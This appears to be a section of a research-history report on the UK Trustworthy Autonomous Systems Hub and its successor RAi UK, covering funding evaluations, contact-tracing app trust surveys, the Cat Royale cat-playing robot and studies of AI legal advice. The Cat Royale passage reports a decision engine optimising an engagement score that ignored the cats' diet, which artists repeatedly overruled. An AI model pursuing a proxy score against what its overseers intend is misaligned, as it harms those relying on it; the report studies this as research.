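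The Hub had access to the right people on regulation. Speakers at the showcase came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the Military Aviation Authority and the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. But officials attend many conferences, so we cannot tell from their presence whether they changed a rule because of the Hub's findings.

The Hub's successor, RAi UK, has been frank about the remaining problems with certification and industrial use. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which it published with the European Trustworthy AI Association in November 2025, draws on the TAS programme and similar work in France and Germany. It concludes that moving such approaches from individual projects or hubs into mainstream industry "remains a significant challenge". It reports that there was still no clear way to approve the organisations that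 would assess AI systems, or to monitor compliance, and that audits were often too expensive for small firms. These admissions are more credible than praise would have been, because RAi UK had reason to present the Hub as a success.

The difficulty arose partly because the technology changed. When the Hub opened, its typical case was a drone or a car, and engineers could hope to certify a machine for a stated use, such as driving on motorways. This was the Hub's best answer to the certification problem, but it had become less useful by 2025, when many organisations were using large language models, which people apply to almost anything. RAi UK acknowledges in its paper that certifying a system for one domain does not work well when nobody can list the domains in advance.

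The only outside evaluation is of the whole fund that paid for the programme. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026) covers £831 million of spending on 34 programmes. It found that papers from the fund had authors from a wider mix of disciplines than other UKRI papers, scoring 1.35 against 1.10 (the world average is 1). Policy documents also cited them more often, scoring 1.71 against 1.20 for other UKRI grants (the British average is 1).

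These results are encouraging about the fund's general approach, which the Hub shared. They cannot show how TAS performed, because it had only about 4 per cent of the money and the other programmes covered subjects as remote from it as plant diseases and modern slavery. Technopolis also gathered its evidence early, between March and July 2025. That was less than a year after the Hub's grant ended, and Technopolis expected outcomes to take two or three years to appear after a programme closed.

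The Hub did best at building a community. It brought people from many disciplines to the same meetings, and a good number were still working together after its funding ended. In its paper, RAi UK asks how to create "a sustained, international equivalent" of the Hub, which is a compliment but also an admission that the Hub was temporary. Much of this community stayed together on a new grant from the same funder, so nobody yet knows how well it would last without one.

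### Responsible AI UK

That new grant was for RAi UK, which began in May 2023 and overlapped with the Hub for 16 months. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* describes a five-year programme with £31 million from UKRI, while RAi UK's *Vision to Reality* (2024) gives £35 million. The larger figure may include money UKRI later added for further projects.

Many of the people at RAi UK had been involved in the Hub. Ramchurn became chief executive and McAuley took charge of special projects. Kate Devlin, who had directed the Hub's advocacy and engagement, became deputy chair of public engagement and policy work. Angela Westley, the Hub's former operations manager, became head of operations. Neff, one of the plenary speakers in Edinburgh, was deputy chief executive.

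Fischer chaired RAi UK's Research Pillar. He was also to lead its "Coordinating Keystone", a set of projects that 15 early-career researchers would develop. This probably became RAi UK's Cornerstone programme, in which postdoctoral researchers run their own small projects and learn to write proposals and manage budgets. One of these projects, led by Dowthwaite, surveyed 36 artists and other creative workers about AI and used the answers to plan new artworks.

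In July 2025 Bashar Nuseibeh, a professor of computing at the Open University, took over as chair of the Research Pillar. Fischer's post after that is unclear, but he continued his research with the group. The University of Southampton's *Project overview* lists him as a co-author of a 2025 article in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* whose authors were mostly RAi UK researchers.

By August 2025 RAi UK's researchers had recorded 157 publications, 432 public or professional engagement activities and 36 cases of influence on policy. The policy figure is hard to interpret without details of each case, since advising a committee and changing a law could each count as one. Some individual results are easier to judge. In August 2025, for example, a project led by Judy Robertson at the University of Edinburgh sent every secondary school in Scotland a handbook on teaching AI literacy. The project had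 developed materials with six teachers and run sessions for about 200 more.

RAi UK has continued to make small grants, as the Hub did. Under Nuseibeh it has offered "collaboration grants" for short projects that bring researchers together with practitioners and policymakers, according to the University of Warwick's *Supporting mission for advanced research in responsible AI*. Its leaders have also taken up questions that the Hub hardly addressed in 2020. In September 2026 Aled Lloyd Owen, with Neff, Ramchurn and Wendy Hall, published a commentary through RAi UK on a refusal by the American AI company Anthropic. They thought the refusal marked the end of collaboration on assessing the most advanced models.

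The clearest sign of influence on government comes from PROBabLE Futures, a four-year project led by Marion Oswald on the use of AI by police, courts and prisons. Its researchers study what happens when one part of the justice system passes an uncertain result to another, which may then treat it as fact. According to RAi UK's *PROBabLE Futures*, when the policing minister, Sarah Jones, announced a new centre called PoliceAI, she promised to deepen the government's existing collaboration with the team, which she misnamed "Progressive Futures".

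## What did Fischer's own studies during the Hub years find?

During the Hub years, Fischer co-wrote studies of a contact-tracing app, a robot that played with cats, and legal advice from AI. The lead authors were Liz Dowthwaite and Cecily Pepper on the app, and Eike Schneiders on the robot and the legal advice. As in Fischer's earlier fieldwork, the researchers were interested in what people do with a system as well as what they say about it.

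However, only the robot team observed behaviour directly. The app researchers relied on people's own accounts of what they had done, and the legal experiments measured what people said they would be willing to do.

### Who used the NHS COVID-19 app, and who trusted it

The UK government released the NHS COVID-19 app on 24 September 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which other users' phones came close, and for how long. When someone reported a positive test, it automatically told that person's close contacts to stay at home for up to ten days. The app suited the Hub's questions well because it made decisions that could cost people their wages, and people were free to refuse it.

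The acknowledgements in three papers on the app list research council grants but do not mention the Hub. Horizon Digital Economy Research, where Dowthwaite worked, describes the papers as joint work with the Hub, so they count as both Hub research and Fischer's own.

For *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (2021), Dowthwaite, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 1,001 people aged 16 to 75 in December 2020. The polling company Ipsos MORI chose them to match the population by age, gender and region. Of the 963 who had heard of the app, about half had installed and kept it. Those who intended to install it mostly wanted to help the NHS or protect their friends and family. Among those who did not want it, the most common reason given was that they didn't want to be tracked.

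In *The relationship between trust and attitudes towards the COVID-19 digital contact-tracing app*, Dowthwaite, Wagner and colleagues (2022) used the same survey to give each person a trust score from 1 to 5. The score averaged their agreement with eight statements, such as that the app was reliable and stored data securely.

| Group | People | Share of those who had heard of the app | Average trust in the app |
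|---|---|---|---|
| Had the app | 490 | 51% | 3.89 |
| Intended to install it | 128 | 13% | 3.77 |
| Had deleted it | 81 | 8% | 3.24 |
| Did not intend to install it | 264 | 27% | 2.78 |

Trust and use were clearly correlated, but a single survey can't show which came first. People may have installed the app because they trusted it, or come to trust it after using it for weeks without problems. Two of the eight statements were about whether other people would install the app and obey it, so doubts about other people could also lower someone's score.

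Trust in the app rose with trust in the organisations around it. The correlation was 0.53 for the UK government, 0.51 for the local council and 0.47 for the NHS, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Worry about how the app would use personal data hardly correlated with trust (−0.18). That figure leaves out the 264 people who did not want the app, 40 per cent of whom had said they didn't want to be tracked, so it doesn't show that privacy was unimportant.

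Many people trusted an app that they misunderstood. Only 136 of 699 respondents knew that software alone decided who should self-isolate. More than half thought that humans and the app decided together, and a quarter thought that humans decided alone. Yet most felt that they understood how the app worked, and those who felt this more strongly also trusted it more. Dowthwaite and colleagues suggest that believing a human checked the decisions may have falsely raised people's trust. One of 12 people they interviewed before the app's release, for example, said that they would take an instruction to self-isolate more seriously from a person, who "must have checked everything".

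All 12 interviewees were willing to install a contact-tracing app, though some had doubts about it. The 2022 paper concludes that negative attitudes held before the app's release persisted and affected later use. The research design can't establish that, because the interviewees and the survey respondents were different people.

### Using the app without trusting it

Dowthwaite and colleagues found that app users reported less compliance with instructions to self-isolate than others said they intended. Of the 66 users whom the app had told to self-isolate, 30 (45 per cent) reported that they had followed the instruction entirely. Among 418 users who had never received such an instruction, 71 per cent said that they would follow it entirely. The difference was statistically significant, but it was between two separate groups, one of them small, so it does not show that individuals failed to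 do what they had intended. People tend to exaggerate their good behaviour in surveys, so the true gap may have been wider.

Some people also used the app for reasons that had little to do with trust, so counting installations would have overstated confidence in it. Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents agreed more strongly than White respondents that they'd had no choice but to install it, and were more likely to say that their job required it. They were also about twice as likely to have deleted it (14 per cent against 7 per cent), although the 14 per cent was only 16 people.

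The sample also included 106 people, about one in ten respondents, who lived in Scotland or Northern Ireland, although the app was for England and Wales. Some of them may have had no reason to install it, or may have answered about a different app. The survey left out anyone not on Ipsos MORI's online panel, and the researchers did not separate the effects of age, education and ethnicity.

### What changed after a year

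Pepper, Reyes-Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Trust and Changes in Use After a Year*, followed a separate and much smaller group. Forty people had completed the same questionnaire in late 2020, and nine of them gave interviews about a year later. The interviewer asked each person to answer the questions again, then asked about the differences from their old answers. By then two of the nine had deleted the app, and one had never installed it.

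The interviewees had found faults that testing the software alone might miss. One worked in a school where children were not careful to keep apart, and expected that leaving the app on would bring constant instructions to self-isolate. Another received an alert when her husband did not, and could not find out why. Others had heard of alerts being triggered through the wall of the house next door.

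In July 2021 the app sent so many alerts that the press called it a "pingdemic". More than 600,000 people received one in a single week. One interviewee thought this showed that the app was working, since infections were rising, while others took such problems as a reason to lose confidence. Both reactions make sense. Dowthwaite and colleagues cite an estimate that the app cut second-wave cases by about a quarter, but someone who spent ten days at home after an alert that seemed wrong couldn't tell whether the app had ever kept them from catching the virus.

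The interviewees considered both competence and intentions when explaining whom they trusted. They generally thought big technology companies were capable but self-interested, while small pubs, councils and the NHS meant well but might not be capable enough. This fits Cameron and colleagues' argument that judgements about good intentions apply to whoever deploys a machine.

Use of the app also fell for reasons other than distrust. The pandemic had dropped out of the news, venues no longer asked people to check in, and vaccines made some feel safe. One interviewee ignored an alert because cancelling trains and a hotel would have cost money, then tested negative and went on holiday. Another kept using the app despite privacy concerns, to protect "the grandma next door". One person came to trust it more because it crashed less than at first.

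Pepper and colleagues recruited through their own networks, and all nine interviewees had degrees. The interviews are good evidence of why people might give up an app, but they can't show how common each reason was. Measuring that would take a larger panel, like the one in Exley, Boadu and colleagues (2026), *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*, which began with 2,023 smartphone users in October 2020 and ran for over a year.

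Fischer helped design the follow-up, obtain its funding and edit the paper. Dowthwaite conducted the interviews, and Pepper, Gisela Reyes-Cruz and Ana Rita Pena analysed them and wrote the first draft.

### A robot that played with cats

Cat Royale let the researchers watch trust, or something like it, as it happened. The Hub had made Blast Theory, a Brighton artists' group, its "creative ambassadors" and invited them to make a work about trust in autonomous systems. They built a luxurious enclosure for three cats, Ghostbuster, Clover and Pumpkin, with a robot arm in the middle. The cats spent six hours a day there for 12 days, and the robot offered them more than 500 games and treats. Audiences in Brisbane and London watched edited film of the results.

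Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans*, describe how each game came about:

1. Cameras and image-recognition software identified the cats and where they were. The team had trained the software on 7,353 videos that volunteers had labelled.
2. About six minutes after the last game, a program called the decision engine proposed a new one for a particular cat, such as chasing a feathered toy.
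3. An artist accepted the proposal or asked for another.
4. A robot operator started the arm and held down a "dead man's switch". The arm moved only while the operator pressed it.
5. The artists scored how keenly each cat had played, from 0 to 5, and the engine used the scores to choose later games.

In the first days the engine tried games more or less at random to find out what each cat liked. As scores came in, it increasingly chose games that had already worked. Meanwhile a welfare officer rated each cat's stress every 15 minutes, on a scale from "fully relaxed" to "terrified".

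The artists rejected 226 of the engine's proposals, probably about three in ten. Some games had come up too often, one might have broken the arm, and another needed a ball run that was already blocked. The artists also turned down treats when a cat had eaten enough. The engine was optimising an engagement score that took no account of diet. This is a small example of the specification problem from the programme's 2021 workshop, with the artists correcting for what the score left out each time.

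The operator had to deal with unexpected physical problems. On the third day the arm swung a feather boa into some pipes, which could have broken and hit the cats. The operator let go of the dead man's switch to stop the arm, untangled the boa by moving the arm's joints one at a time, and finished the game. Afterwards the team shortened the stick that held the boa. On the tenth day Clover discovered that she could overpower the arm by pulling on it from a certain angle. For a moment the operator could not control it, and Clover eventually took a toy bird, whose string tipped over the water fountain.

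### Autonomy and responsibility in Cat Royale

*TAS for Cats* (Schneiders, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2023), which Fischer co-wrote for TAS '23, first presents Cat Royale as an autonomous system and then examines how many people it took to develop and run it. The robot needed artists, two operators, a welfare officer, someone to look after the toys, and the cats' owner, though to an audience it seemed to play with the cats by itself. The paper uses Cat Royale to discuss autonomy, trustworthiness and responsibility together.

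During a session, the artist could overrule the engine, and the operator could overrule both by releasing the switch. The welfare officer could also stop the robot, but never had to. *Charting Ethical Tensions in Multispecies Technology Research through Beneficiary-Epistemology Space* (2024) reports that artists, vets and researchers met every day to review the welfare officer's observations and adjust the project. Before the sessions began, the team had gone through an 18-month ethical review, according to *Cat Royale* (2025), a later account of the project.

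Schneiders and colleagues draw two main lessons. Designers should plan the surroundings as well as the robot, as the team did by providing high perches where the cats could retreat. They should also deliberately keep people involved, instead of treating every human job as one that software should eventually take over. The second lesson is persuasive for pets, since people keep cats partly because they enjoy playing with them. It is harder to apply to a hospital or a warehouse, where supervising a machine may be tedious and the owner may have bought it to save labour.

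The cats could not answer a questionnaire about whether they trusted the robot, so the team let them refuse to play by walking away. The cats came down from their perches to play, and waited at the enclosure door before sessions. But the researchers noticed in one typical game that the cats watched the toy and seemed uninterested in the robot arm, so their play was evidence that they liked the toy but not that they trusted the robot.

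The project also can't show that the engine learned to entertain cats. Schneiders and colleagues did not set out to evaluate this, and they did not compare the engine's choices with random ones or with a person playing with the cats using string. The artists who scored the games had also approved them, and wanted good footage. The better evidence about trust comes from the people involved, who received several hundred recommendations from the engine and often rejected them.

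### Fischer's case against generative AI

Fischer (2023), *Generative AI Considered Harmful*, is a five-page paper for a conference on conversational interfaces. Fischer wrote it alone, and it sets out his own view, not the Hub's.

Fischer argues that both engineering and using systems such as ChatGPT cause or could cause harm. He wants researchers who study interaction to treat the places where people develop and use ChatGPT as "active sites of production", meaning that they should ask who produces the outputs, how, for what purpose, and with what consequences for society.

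If a chatbot gives a tenant bad advice about an eviction, an engineer might look for the error in the model. A researcher following Fischer's approach would also study the company that chose to release the chatbot, how the tenant asked the question, and what the tenant did with the answer. The harm comes from all of these, and correcting one sentence of output might leave most of them unchanged.

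The title is open to a serious objection, because calling a technology harmful overall requires weighing its harms against its benefits and against what people would do without it. The tenant may be unable to afford a lawyer, and without the imperfect advice may get none. The argument also has an internal tension, because if the effects depend on the setting, they could be good in some settings and bad in others. Fischer could reply that he wanted to provoke researchers into studying those settings, which would reveal benefits too. That is a good defence of the research he proposes, but the title still goes beyond what anyone could know before doing it.

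### Whose legal advice would people follow?

The next year Fischer helped test how people respond to such advice. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), Schneiders, Seabrooke, Fischer and colleagues report three experiments with people who had no legal training. The paper appeared in September 2024, just after the Hub's grant ended, though the work must have started earlier.

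The researchers obtained advice from lawyers and from a large language model, and asked participants how willing they would be to act on it. In both of the first two experiments, participants who did not know the source were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. In the third, participants tried to identify the source of the advice, and did better than chance but made many mistakes.

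These results are compatible, because a person who can spot a chatbot's style when asked to look for it may not notice it when deciding what to do. The results therefore do not show that participants recognised the machine and preferred it anyway.

The preference also does not show that the model gave better advice. The researchers did not match the two sources for length or difficulty of language, because they wanted each to answer as it normally would, so people may have preferred clearer or more confident writing. The researchers warn that a confident tone can lead clients to believe claims that a model has made up. They suggest repeating the test with advice of equal complexity to help separate the effects of wording and content. Newer models may be harder to recognise than those available in 2024.

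The experiments are almost the opposite of what Fischer had called for a year earlier. Hiding the source let the researchers isolate the effect of the text, but it also removed much of the setting in which people normally seek advice. Clients usually know whether they are dealing with a lawyer or a chatbot. They may also have waited weeks for the lawyer, as the researchers sometimes did, whereas the model answered almost at once.

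Real clients also have something to lose, so someone who rates a chatbot's legal advice highly in an experiment might still hesitate to use it to fight an eviction. The contact-tracing survey found a similar gap between what people said and did, with far more saying they would fully obey an alert than reporting that they had done so when they received one.
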